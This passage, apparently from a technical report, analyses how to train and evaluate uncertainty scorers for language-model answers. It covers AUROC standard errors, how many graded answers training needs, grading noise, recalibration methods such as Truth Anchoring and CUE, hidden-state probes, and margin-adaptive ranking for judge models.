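A formula that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982 allows for this. It estimates the standard error of an AUROC, which is how much the AUROC would typically vary from one sample of answers to another. Let A be the AUROC, m the number of wrong answers and n the number of right ones. The standard error is the square root of

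[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn).

Q₁ is the probability that two random wrong answers both score above one random right answer, and Q₂ is the probability that one random wrong answer scores above two random right ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

For an AUROC of 0.75 with 40 wrong and 160 right answers, Q₁ is 0.6 and Q₂ is 0.643. The three terms in the brackets are 0.19, 1.46 and 12.78. Dividing their sum by 6,400 and taking the square root gives 0.047. If the pairs were independent, only the first term would remain and the standard error would be 0.005. The 6,400 pairs are worth about 83 independent ones. (Medical researchers plan studies in the same way. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, on a blood test for lung failure, also arrives at 0.047, with 41 patients in one group and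 152 in the other.)

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 0.66 to 0.84. The table gives the standard error for other test sets, all at an AUROC of 0.75.

| Wrong answers | Right answers | Pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 294 | 1,764 | 0.116 |
| 30 | 70 | 2,100 | 0.057 |
| 40 | 160 | 6,400 | 0.047 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 64,000 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.034 |
| 400 | 1,600 | 640,000 | 0.015 |

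Collecting ten times as many right answers barely helps if the set still has only 40 wrong ones. *Resolving power* (2023) shows the same pattern, with an especially large standard error when only 1% of cases belong to the rarer class.

To check whether training helped, the company would compare the new scorer with the raw score on the same test answers. The standard error of the difference is about 0.047 × √(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between the two AUROC estimates. r is usually substantial when the new scorer is built on the raw score. If r is 0.8, the standard error is 0.030, and a real improvement must be about 0.08 to have an 80% chance of showing up as statistically significant. If r is 0, the improvement must be about 0.19. This test set can therefore detect a rise in AUROC from 0.60 to 0.80, but can't reliably detect one from 0.75 to 0.77.

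Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, calculated how many cases are needed to detect an improvement over an AUROC of 0.80 with two groups of equal size. An improvement of 0.10 required 36 to 142 cases per group, while one of 0.02 required 909 to 3,709. The low end of each range is for continuous scores that are strongly correlated with each other.

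These calculations may be optimistic. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) notes that the Hanley and McNeil intervals are often too narrow, partly because the formula underestimates the variance, and that the formula assumes no ties. Scores based on agreement among ten samples have many ties. A bootstrap avoids that assumption. It draws questions from the test set at random with replacement, recomputes both AUROCs, and repeats this about 1,000 times to measure how much the difference varies. Neither method accounts for variation due to the choice of training set, so it is also worth training the scorer on several different splits.

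### How many graded answers training needs

In an early experiment, Kapoor and colleagues had six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral answer about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets, and held out 2,000 for converting scores into probabilities. They then trained each model to predict whether its answers were right, using cross-entropy rather than a pairwise loss. They got the best results by training adapters (small sets of extra weights inside the model's layers) and asking the model in words whether the answer was correct.

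In one experiment on open-ended questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, training on 1,000 graded answers was almost as useful as training on 20,000. More answers kept helping, but by less after about 5,000. The smallest training set had 200 answers.

The figure of 1,000 doesn't apply directly to a small scorer on a frozen model. Adapters change the judging copy's hidden states, and a probe on unchanged hidden states did worse on the open-ended questions. A scorer with few parameters may need fewer labels, but it may also stop improving sooner.

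More recent studies report needing fewer labels, with some caveats. *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) reports that a probe trained on 100 labels had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for the full training set. With 500 labels, the AUROC was within 0.006 of the full-set result. But the test used HaluEval, the dataset on which Hussain and Kantarcioglu's word comparison scored 0.98, so the probe may have quickly learned to recognise wording.

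*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model writes its solution, whether the solution will be right. The gains levelled off at 300 to 400 examples. But these probes learned from another probe, which read the finished solutions and was trained on the full set of labels, so the method used many more labels overall.

A classifier that learns from text alone can need thousands of labels. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a text classifier failed completely with 2,100 labelled examples. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.70 with 5,300 examples and 0.95 with about 21,000. A scorer that only adjusts one existing signal needs far fewer labels, and a later section covers tests with 8 to 128.

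### Ways to grade

Exact match accepts an answer only if it is the same as the reference answer, usually ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It works well for multiple choice but rejects correct answers that are worded differently.

Grading by word overlap is less strict. The most common version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. It divides that length by the length of the answer (precision) and by the length of the reference (recall), then combines the two into an F1 score. Researchers often count an answer as right if it scores at least 0.3. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". Precision is 1/6, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.29, so the correct answer fails. If the reference is "12 March 1921" and the model writes "12 March 1912", F1 is 0.67 and the wrong answer passes.

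A judge model is another language model that reads the question, the reference and the answer, and decides whether the answer is right. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared one with ROUGE-L on 200 answers graded by people. People agreed with 74% of the judge's "wrong" verdicts but only 40% of ROUGE-L's. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary answers.

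The choice of grader changed which uncertainty scores looked good. For Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, a set of real search questions, perplexity (a length-averaged version of answer probability) had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE-L grades and 0.584 with the judge's. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but it divides by the lower figure; relative to the original AUROC, the drop is 31%. Semantic entropy fell only from 0.836 to 0.729, so it was slightly worse than perplexity with ROUGE-L grades but much better with the judge's. ROUGE-L can also distort results in the other direction. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, perplexity's AUROC rose from 0.733 with ROUGE-L grades to 0.789 with the judge's.

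### What wrong grades do

Random grading mistakes blur the difference between right and wrong answers. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derived the effect on the AUROC. If a is the share of "right" grades that are mistaken and b is the share of "wrong" grades that are mistaken, their result simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5)(1 − a − b).

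Suppose staff misgrade a random 10% of the company's 300 answers. On average, they mark 102 answers as wrong, of which 21 are actually right, and 198 as right, of which 9 are actually wrong. If the true AUROC is 0.75, the measured AUROC is then about 0.69. If only 5% of the answers were actually wrong, the same error rate would lower the measured AUROC to 0.58, because most of the answers marked wrong would be right.

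The same factor, 1 − a − b, appears in pairwise training. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, proved that random mistakes multiply the true loss by this factor and add extra terms. These terms are constant, and so harmless, if the loss at d plus the loss at −d is the same for every gap d. The pair error meets this condition, but the logistic and hinge losses don't. For the logistic loss, the sum is 1.39 at a gap of 0 and 4.04 at a gap of 4, so misgraded pairs add a penalty on large gaps in either direction.

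With unlimited data and a flexible scorer, the logistic loss still produces the right order, because the chance of a "wrong" grade rises with the chance of a real error. But grading mistakes shrink the gaps between scores. If 10% of grades are mistaken at random, answers with true error rates of 1% and 5% get "wrong" grades 10.8% and 14% of the time. The score gap that minimizes the loss then falls from 1.65 to 0.30, which is much harder to learn from a few hundred answers.

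The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^d), meets the condition. In Charoenphakdee and colleagues' experiments, losses of this type did better than common alternatives when labels were corrupted. But its slope is almost zero for badly misordered pairs, so training can also leave real mistakes uncorrected. A later section gives results for small scorers trained on corrupted labels.

Grading mistakes that depend on an answer's length or style are worse, because a scorer can learn them. In *The Illusion of Progress*, correct answers of more than 100 tokens failed ROUGE-L. A scorer trained on such grades would learn to treat long answers as wrong, and would score well for doing so on a test set graded the same way. Adding more data with these grades would reinforce the bias. Length can also inflate results. In the same study, repeating Mistral's answers four more times raised the AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852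 to 0.964.

Length can also be a real sign of error, but findings differ on how often. Santilli and colleagues found that length ranked last among uncertainty scores when a judge model graded the answers. In *The Illusion of Progress*, which also used a judge, the average length of Mistral's sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713, close to semantic entropy's 0.732. The prompts may explain the difference, since Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief sentence, so length could vary less.

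Judge models have biases. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model grades the answers and helps produce the uncertainty scores, its mistakes can make the scores look better than they are. The company should use a different model as the judge and have staff grade a random sample of the same answers by hand, without seeing the judge's verdicts. It should then compare the judge's error rates on short and long answers, because a judge that is 95% accurate overall could still be wrong about most of the long ones.

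## Recalibrating from a single uncertainty score

The simplest scorer passes an answer's single raw score u through a curve f, and training sets the curve's shape. The curve has few parameters, so fitting it takes few graded answers, but it can do little to change which answers look riskiest.

### What a curve can do to the order

Suppose f is strictly increasing, so a higher raw score always gives a higher output. Equal scores also give equal outputs, so every pair of a wrong answer and a right answer keeps its order and its pair error, and the AUROC stays the same.

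Taking logarithms, dividing by a temperature and squashing scores into the range from 0 to 1 all leave the AUROC unchanged. This holds for every dataset, whichever loss was used to choose the recalibration curve.

A pairwise ranking loss can still fall, because an increasing curve can stretch the gaps between scores, but it can't improve the order.

The AUROC can change only if the recalibration curve falls or goes flat somewhere. A curve that falls everywhere reverses every pair and turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A. A flat stretch turns pairs into ties, each of which counts as half a correctly ranked pair. A curve that falls in one range and rises in another reorders only some pairs.

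A curve that changes direction helps when errors are common at both ends of the scale. Suppose answers split equally into low, medium and high raw uncertainty, with error rates of 40%, 10% and 40%. The low group might contain popular misconceptions that the model repeats with near certainty. The raw score has an AUROC of 0.5. The AUROC rises to 0.66 if the curve gives the low and high groups the same high output and the medium group a low one.

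A curve that bends can also overfit easily. In the six-answer example, a curve that dipped at 0.6 and rose again by 0.9 would order all nine pairs correctly, but only by fitting a single right answer.

### A limit set by the score's information

If a score says almost nothing about correctness, no curve can rescue it. Srey and colleagues make this precise using mutual information, which measures how much knowing the score reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right. It is zero if the two are unrelated. Let I be this information, measured in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), and let p be the share of right answers. Then

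|AUROC − ½| ≤ √( I / (2p(1 − p)) ).

To prove the bound, let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the score distributions for right and wrong answers assign to the same set of scores. The AUROC can't be further than δ from ½, because it compares draws from those two distributions. Pinsker's inequality implies that I is at least 2p(1 − p)δ². Combining these two results gives the bound.

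For the company, p is 0.7 and 2p(1 − p) is 0.42. A score with 0.01 nats of information about correctness must have an AUROC between 0.35 and 0.65. Processing the score can't add information, so the same limits apply to the output of any recalibration curve. Above about 0.105 nats the bound allows any AUROC, so it is only useful for showing that a score is weak.

The bound doesn't work in reverse, because a score can be informative and still have an AUROC of 0.5. The three-group score above is an example, and it carries about 0.054 nats of information. A non-monotone transformation recovers an ordering from this kind of score.

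Srey and colleagues also show that token entropy can carry no information about whether an answer is right. In their example, a model is split evenly between a right and a wrong answer at one token for every question, and is certain of every other token. The entropy is therefore the same whichever answer it writes. The example does not show that this happens often.

### Truth Anchoring

Truth Anchoring, the method Srey and colleagues propose, is a trained curve of this kind. A small neural network takes one raw score and outputs the probability that the answer is correct. Its training loss is cross-entropy plus a logistic pairwise term with an adjustable weight. The curve doesn't have to be increasing, so higher scores can map to lower probabilities over all or part of the range.

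The experiments covered five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-4B, Ministral-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The ten raw scores included answer probability, entropy, P(True), stated confidence, semantic entropy and several measures of hidden states. The questions came from TriviaQA, PopQA and SciQ, a set of science questions.

For Ministral-3-8B, the ECE averaged over the raw scores fell from 0.271 to 0.096 on TriviaQA, 0.331 to 0.065 on SciQ and 0.353 to 0.138 on PopQA. The average AUROC improved much less, from 0.702 to 0.734 on TriviaQA, 0.644 to 0.699 on SciQ and 0.772 to 0.798 on PopQA.

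Individual results are easier to interpret when compared with the AUROC from simply reversing the score. In the table, CoE-C and CoE-R measure how the hidden state changes from layer to layer, and energy is a score computed from the model's outputs before they are converted to token probabilities.

| Model and dataset | Raw score | Raw AUROC | If reversed | After Truth Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
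| Ministral-3-8B, TriviaQA | Answer probability | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.833 |
| Gemma-2-9B, PopQA | CoE-C | 0.175 | 0.825 | 0.822 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SciQ | CoE-R | 0.380 | 0.620 | 0.640 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SciQ | Semantic entropy | 0.493 | 0.507 | 0.746 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | Energy | 0.699 | 0.301 | 0.630 |

The AUROC in the first row is unchanged, as it would be with an increasing curve. Reversing the sign of the CoE-C score would give almost exactly the same large gain, and reversal also explains most of the gain for CoE-R. It can't explain the gain for semantic entropy, because reversing a score with an AUROC near 0.5 barely changes the AUROC, so that curve must have bent or flattened. For energy, the curve made the ranking worse.

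The full results for the two Llama models, which cover ten scores on three datasets for each model (60 cases), follow the same pattern. The AUROC moved by no more than 0.01 in 35 cases, including 17 with no change. It rose by at least 0.05 in 18 cases, and in 14 of those the raw AUROC was below 0.60. It fell in nine cases. Truth Anchoring mostly leaves good scores unchanged and improves some bad ones, so few individual scores gain close to the average of 0.03 or 0.05.

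Srey and colleagues repeated the Ministral experiments with five random seeds. The average AUROC gains varied little, with standard deviations of 0.001 to 0.004, and all three p-values were below 0.00001. The gains are therefore unlikely to be due to chance differences between training runs, but the tests don't account for chance in the choice of questions, which matters more when the labelled set is small.

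The ECE fell in 58 of the 60 Llama cases, often by a lot. Many of the raw scores were never meant as probabilities, so a large initial ECE is only weak evidence against them, and almost any method of fitting them to graded answers would reduce it. For Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, the ECE of perplexity fell from 0.801 to 0.023, but its final AUROC was only 0.574.

One of the two exceptions is serious. Llama-3.2-3B's stated confidence on PopQA had the best raw AUROC of the 60 cases, 0.948, and was already fairly well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.082. Truth Anchoring left the AUROC unchanged and raised the ECE to 0.301. A company should therefore check how well calibrated the raw score is on held-out answers before replacing it.

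Recalibration can still leave a wrong answer with higher confidence than a correct one, as two of the paper's examples show. A model wrongly answered nitrogen when asked which element makes up about 20% of the atmosphere, and Truth Anchoring lowered its confidence from 0.890 to 0.594. When asked for another word for cellular drinking, a model correctly answered pinocytosis, and its confidence fell from 0.632 to 0.416.

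### Does the ranking term help?

Srey and colleagues varied the weight on the pairwise term. Positive weights sometimes improved results, but the gains were unstable and calibration could suffer.

The proof shows why large gains in ordering are unlikely. If the best curve is increasing, the pairwise term can't improve the order. If the best curve falls or bends, training with cross-entropy can fit that shape too, because it also captures which raw scores go with more errors.

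How much the pairwise loss harms calibration depends partly on whether we compute it on log-odds or on probabilities. Suppose half the answers have a 20% chance of error and the other half have a 50% chance. If we use log-odds and have unlimited data, the true probabilities minimise both the pairwise loss and cross-entropy. If we use probabilities, the true gap is only 0.30, and the pairwise loss pushes the outputs further apart. With equal weight on the two losses, the outputs that minimise the total are about 17% and 56%, which are in the right order but are both wrong.

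With few labels, the pairwise and cross-entropy losses can conflict even on log-odds, because the pairwise loss decreases with wider score gaps whenever the training answers happen to separate well. Cross-entropy alone is the better default for a scorer with a single input.

### Few labels and wrong labels

The next table shows how AUROC and ECE change from the raw score for Ministral-3-8B as the number of graded answers grows, averaged over the raw scores. Positive changes in AUROC and negative changes in ECE are improvements.

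| Graded answers | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, TriviaQA | −0.074 | −0.027 | −0.008 | −0.004 | −0.010 | +0.032 |
| AUROC, SciQ | +0.020 | −0.004 | −0.008 | +0.047 | +0.049 | +0.055 |
| AUROC, PopQA | −0.513 | −0.001 | −0.061 | −0.026 | +0.003 | +0.027 |
| ECE, TriviaQA | −0.123 | −0.125 | −0.128 | −0.127 | −0.161 | −0.175 |
| ECE, SciQ | −0.187 | −0.193 | −0.221 | −0.229 | −0.186 | −0.267 |

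Using 32 labels gave 73% of the full set's improvement in calibration on TriviaQA and 83% on SciQ. This roughly supports Srey and colleagues' conclusion that 32 labels do nearly as well as the full set, but the conclusion doesn't hold for ordering. With 32 labels, the average AUROC was below that of the raw scores on all three datasets, and even 128 labels produced a clear gain on only one.

With eight labels on PopQA, recalibration almost completely reversed the ranking. The average AUROC fell from 0.772 to about 0.26, close to the 0.23 that reversing every score would have given. Eight answers are too few to tell whether the curve should rise or fall. With four wrong and four right answers, a score with a true AUROC of 0.7 would appear worse than chance roughly 15% of the time, by the Hanley and McNeil formula. Anyone with so few labels should fix the direction in advance and fit only an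 increasing curve, which can't change the order of the scores.

In a second test, Srey and colleagues corrupted a share of the labels. On SciQ, the AUROC gain shrank only from 0.055 with clean labels to 0.039 with 30% corrupted. It became a loss of 0.006 at 40% and 0.147 at 50%. This fits the earlier result that random grading mistakes shrink the gaps between scores but preserve their order until the labels carry no information.

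When half the labels were corrupted, ECE was as misleading as it is for a constant forecast. The average AUROC on SciQ was 0.497, no better than chance, yet the ECE was two-thirds lower than for the raw scores. On TriviaQA, the scorers trained on half-corrupted labels had a lower ECE than those trained on clean ones (0.043 against 0.096), probably because they learned to output about 50% for every question and Ministral answered about half of the questions correctly.

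### Adding a second score

A second score removes the limit, because an answer's rank then depends on two numbers. Suppose two wrong answers have score pairs (0.9, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9), and two right answers have (0.5, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.5). Each score alone orders three of the four right-wrong pairs correctly, giving an AUROC of 0.75. The sum of the scores is 1.3 for both wrong answers and 0.6 for both right ones, so its AUROC is 1.

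Srey and colleagues trained Truth Anchoring on pairs of raw scores and found that AUROC improved noticeably. They suggest that scores from different sources, such as CoE-C (which comes from the hidden states) and the confidence the model states in words, complement each other. They leave open how best to choose and combine scores.

Combining scores doesn't always help. In *Towards Harmonized Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models*, Li, Long and colleagues (2025) compared weighted combinations of two existing scores with the better score of each pair. Most combinations brought little or no improvement, and some did worse. Many of the scores were computed from the same token probabilities, so combining them added little information. A weighted average also can't reverse a score or transform it nonlinearly, as a trained network can.

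### Adding the text of the question

Li and colleagues concluded that a correction needs information from outside the existing scores. Their method, CUE (short for Corrector for Uncertainty Estimation), gets it from the question:

1. Grade the frozen model's answers and attach each grade to its question. An answer passes if it overlaps strongly with the reference or if GPT-3.5 judges it equivalent.
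2. Use cross-entropy to train a small text encoder, such as RoBERTa or DeBERTa, to predict from the question alone whether the model will answer wrongly.
3. Rescale the raw uncertainty scores to run from 0 to 1, and take a weighted average of the raw score and the encoder's prediction. Choose the weight on held-out graded answers.

The encoder can learn that the model does poorly on certain kinds of questions, such as those about minor football clubs, regardless of the model's token probabilities. But the encoder's input doesn't include the answer, so it makes the same prediction for a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

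On TriviaQA, Li and colleagues trained the encoder on 5,000 questions, many more than the company has. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the encoder alone had an AUROC of 0.699, the best raw scores had 0.809, and the best combination had 0.821. When they replaced the encoder's prediction with GPT-4o's prediction of which questions the model would get wrong, the result was no better than the best raw score.

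Weak raw scores gained more, though the largest gain is misleading. For the same model, the AUROC of a score based on the similarity of sampled answers rose from 0.196 to 0.698. The encoder alone has nearly the same AUROC, so the search probably gave the raw score almost no weight. Reversing the raw score would have given 0.804. The paper's text reports an average AUROC gain of 0.27 on TriviaQA, but the gains in the 18 results it lists average 0.084, with a median of 0.047.

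These experiments also cast doubt on the biggest gains from Truth Anchoring. On TriviaQA, Li and colleagues measured a raw AUROC of 0.809 for semantic entropy with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while Srey and colleagues measured only 0.429 with the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. Truth Anchoring raised the 0.429 to 0.687, still well below 0.809. The prompts, sampling and grading may all have differed, but the curve may partly have made up for problems in how Srey and colleagues computed the raw score.

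Srey and colleagues compared the two methods on Ministral-3-8B. Averaged over the three datasets, CUE raised the AUROC by 0.073 and Truth Anchoring by 0.038. Truth Anchoring improved calibration more. It cut the ECE by 0.219 according to the results for each dataset, or 0.140 according to the paper's text, while CUE cut it by 0.113. This may be partly because CUE averages a trained probability with a rescaled raw score, which isn't a probability. In Li and colleagues' own test on TriviaQA, the encoder alone had an ECE of 0.067, lower than any of the combinations.

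### When one score is enough

Fitting a curve to one score is enough if that score already ranks the company's answers well and the company only needs probabilities. It is also enough if the score reliably ranks the answers in reverse. With 45 wrong and 105 right answers for training, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.05, so the company should reverse a score only if its measured AUROC is below about 0.40, or if it has a good independent reason to expect a reversal.

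Bends need stronger evidence. If the company divides its 150 training answers by raw score into five groups of 30, each group's error rate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. A 10-point dip in the middle could easily be chance, but the drop from 40% to 10% in the earlier example probably isn't. A real bend should also reappear when the company trains on a different split.

A single curve also fails when the same raw score means different things for different questions. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) criticises standard calibration methods because they can't account for a model being more confident in some domains than in others. Suppose answers with a raw score of 0.5 are wrong 60% of the time on billing questions and 20% of the time on delivery questions. If the two are equally common, the curve gives both a 40% chance of error. That matches their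 combined error rate, so the ECE doesn't reveal the problem, but separate error rates for each topic do. One solution is to fit a curve for each topic, though dividing 150 graded answers among several topics leaves few for each curve.

If the score carries little information, the outputs cluster near the overall error rate (30% for the company), much like a constant forecast. If the company then refused every answer with an output above 20%, it would refuse almost all of them, and adjusting the curve further would not help.

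## Training a small network on more of the frozen model's signals

A curve fitted to one raw score gives the same confidence to any two answers with the same score. A scorer that uses more of the frozen model's signals can separate them. For example, a wrong answer and a right answer with equal token probabilities may still have different hidden states.

More signals also make it easier to fit accidents. A hidden state contains several thousand numbers, and the company has only 150 training answers.

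### Choosing the signals

Most trained scorers read a hidden state, usually a single vector from one layer at one token. If that token is the last one in the answer, the score can differ between sampled answers to the same question. If it is the last token of the question, every answer gets the same score, as with CUE's encoder, because the model hasn't written anything yet.

Correctness probes often work better on an earlier layer than on the final one. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained correctness probes on 11 models. For the eight models with at least a billion parameters, the best layer was between 46% and 75% of the way through the network.

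Token probabilities take less storage than hidden states, but answers differ in length, so the scorer needs summaries such as the lowest token probability or the average entropy. Another option is to vary the prompt and record how the model's probabilities change. This works without access to hidden states but requires a separate run for every prompt.

### The training loop

The frozen model only has to process each answer once, because training uses the saved signals.

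1. Run the frozen model on each graded answer and save the signals with the grade. The scorer in *HSRM* (2026), for example, learns entirely from saved hidden states.
2. Set aside some questions, with all their answers, for deciding when to stop. Suppose the company sets aside 30 of its 150 training answers, 9 wrong and 21 right.
3. Rescale each signal to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the remaining training answers, so that signals with large values don't dominate.
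4. Pair wrong answers with right ones. The company's remaining 36 wrong and 84 right answers make 3,024 pairs, few enough to use all of them in every update. With a larger set, draw a random batch of pairs each time.
5. Pass both answers in each pair through the same scorer. Compute the logistic loss on the gap between their scores, before squashing the scores into the range from 0 to 1, and change the scorer's parameters to lower the average loss.
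6. Compute the AUROC on the set-aside answers at regular intervals. Keep the best version, and stop when the AUROC hasn't improved for, say, 20 checks.

A linear scorer computes the score v · h, where h is the list of signals and v is a list of weights, so the gap for a pair is v · (h_wrong − h_right). Minimising the logistic pairwise loss is then the same as fitting a logistic regression to the differences without an intercept, which would cancel in the subtraction. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes ranking probes of this kind, fitted in 60 updates that each used all the pairs.

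Thirty set-aside answers are too few for choosing among many settings. With 9 wrong and 21 right answers, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of 0.105. The ranking probes in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* came from a search over 36 settings. If the company tried 36 equally good settings whose AUROC estimates had a correlation of 0.8, the best would score about 0.10 above the average by luck. The company should try only a handful of settings and compare them with cross-validation, setting aside each fifth of the training questions in turn.

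### Linear probe or small network

A linear probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has 4,096 weights, and a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units on the same input has 532,737 parameters. Either can memorise the company's training set. When there are more signals than answers, a linear probe can almost always rank every training pair correctly, even if the signals are unrelated to errors. A perfect training AUROC is therefore no evidence that the probe works. Penalising large weights reduces this overfitting, as does first compressing the hidden state to a few dimensions.

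Cho and colleagues provide evidence for keeping the scorer simple. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Across nine models, several more flexible classifiers came within 0.02 AUROC of a linear probe, and so did a much simpler rule. The rule compresses the hidden states to between two and eight dimensions, averages them separately for right and wrong answers, and scores a new answer by which average it is closer to. With 400 labels for Qwen2-7B, its AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.894 for the linear probe. Keeping more dimensions lowered the AUROC, which for GPT-2 fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32.

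Cho and colleagues also report that 25 labels recover 90% of the full-data AUROC for GPT-2. The AUROC with 25 labels is 0.69, and because chance is 0.5, this is only about 70% of the full-data gain over chance. The answers also came from the dataset, not the models, which can make errors easier to detect, although they checked that length didn't explain their results.

A network is more likely to help when there are many more labels. In *Grounded or Guessing?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) had 20,000 labels for each of five models that answer questions about images. Their automatic search could have chosen a linear probe, but it chose a network in all 50 runs. A network also helps when risk doesn't rise or fall steadily with a signal, as in the next method.

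### Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking

*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) applies pairwise training to models that act as judges. The judge reads a request and two responses, then picks the better one. Its choice counts as right if a person made the same choice.

The signals come from simulated annotators, an idea from earlier work by Jung, Brahman and Choi. Each simulated annotator is a set of five example comparisons in the judge's prompt, with the preferred response marked in each. The earlier method used five annotators, averaged the judge's probability for each response over the five prompts, and took the larger average as the judge's confidence.

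Jin and colleagues instead prompt the judge with every non-empty subset of each annotator's five examples. Five examples have 31 such subsets, so five annotators give 155 prompts. For each prompt, they record the probability the judge assigns to the first response. These 155 probabilities are the scorer's input, so every new item also needs 155 runs of the judge.

A linear scorer would suit this input badly because it puts probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 for the first response at opposite ends of its scale, although both mean that the judge is confident. A network can give both a high confidence score. This one has hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units, with 12,609 parameters in all, and outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. For each dataset, Jin and colleagues generated about 3,000 training examples, drew 5,000 random pairs from them, and trained the network on those pairs in 30 passes.

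### How the margin adapts

For a pair with gap d, the loss is

log(1 + e^(−(d − γ)/0.1)),

where γ is the margin. A pair whose gap equals γ has the same loss, 0.693, that a tie would have without a margin. Jin and colleagues choose γ during training by minimising

average pair loss + βN/γ,

where N is the square root of the sum of the squared weights and β is a fixed setting, 0.0001. A larger margin raises the first term and lowers the second. Training alternates between updating the weights with γ fixed and choosing the best γ with the weights fixed.

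We can estimate where γ settles by setting the derivative with respect to γ to zero, which gives γ = √(βN/(10s)). Here s is the average push on the pairs, and the 10 comes from dividing by 0.1. If N is 10 and s is 0.3, γ is about 0.02, which is tiny on a scale from 0 to 1. The method may therefore work mainly by penalising large weights rather than by demanding wide gaps. We can't tell from the experiments, because the plain ranking loss has neither the margin nor the penalty, and Jin and colleagues test neither alone.

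### The generalisation bound

The training objective is based on a bound on how often the scorer will misorder new pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂(γ) + C √( (Φ + ln(3m/δ)) / (γ²(m − 1)) ).

- R is the probability that the scorer misorders a new pair.
- R̂(γ) is the share of training pairs with a gap below γ. It counts a correctly ordered pair as an error if the gap is too small.
- m is the number of training pairs, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails.
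- C is a constant that the statement of the bound leaves unspecified.
- Φ measures the network's complexity.

For a network with n layers of h units each,

Φ = n² h ln(nh) × (product of all a²) × (sum of all b²/a²).

Here a is the most a layer's weights can stretch an input (the spectral norm), and b is the square root of the sum of the layer's squared weights (the Frobenius norm). The product of the a² values limits how much a small change in the signals can move the score. The ratio b²/a² is 1 if a layer responds to only one direction in its input, and larger if it responds to more.

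A larger margin shrinks the complexity term but raises R̂(γ). (The paper's introduction has the first effect backwards.)

The bound is too loose to guarantee anything for this network. With n = 4, h = 64 and m = 5,000, the complexity term is 2.1 even if every a, every ratio, γ and C are generously set to 1, and a misordering rate can never exceed 1. Reducing the margin γ to 0.02 raises the term to over 100. The bound is more useful as a guide to what to penalise, although the training objective replaces the whole complexity term with the much simpler N/γ.

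### Pairs that share examples

The bound also assumes that the training pairs are independent, but the 5,000 pairs are drawn from about 3,000 examples, so each example appears in 3.3 pairs on average. Pairs drawn at random are independent if the set of examples is treated as fixed, but the guarantee then covers only other pairs from the same 3,000 examples. It doesn't cover the new examples that matter in use.

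The Hanley and McNeil formula gives a rough estimate of how many independent pairs a set of pairs is equivalent to. Suppose the judge disagrees with people on 900 of the 3,000 examples, and the scorer has an AUROC of 0.7. After allowing for the noise from using only 5,000 of the 1.89 million possible pairs, those 5,000 are equivalent to about 1,300 independent pairs. Using 1,300 for m instead of 5,000 roughly doubles the complexity term. The increase is greater for the company, because the 4,725 possible pairs among its 150 training answers are equivalent to only about 88 independent ones, which makes the term about seven times larger.

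### Results with judge models

The table gives AUROCs with Mistral-7B as the judge. HH-RLHF contains human preferences about helpful and harmless responses, AlpacaEval covers instruction following, Chatbot Arena covers open conversation, and TL;DR covers summaries.

| Score | AlpacaEval | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the judge's choice | 0.580 | 0.526 | 0.665 | 0.581 |
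| One random annotator | 0.567 | 0.620 | 0.663 | 0.601 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.582 | 0.600 | 0.677 | 0.599 |
| Plain ranking loss | 0.618 | 0.615 | 0.703 | 0.608 |
| Adaptive margin | 0.667 | 0.681 | 0.713 | 0.641 |

On HH-RLHF, the plain ranking loss did slightly worse than one random annotator, which takes a single prompt and no training. It also did worse than simulated annotators there with two of the other four judges, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B. Across five judges and four datasets, the plain loss beat the best untrained score in 17 of 20 cases, and its average advantage over all 20 was 0.020. The adaptive version beat the plain loss in all 20, by 0.041 on average.

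The plain and adaptive versions used the same signals and network, so comparing them is fair. The untrained scores were based on less information. Simulated annotators used five prompts and 25 labelled examples, while the trained scorers used 155 prompts and about 3,000 training examples.

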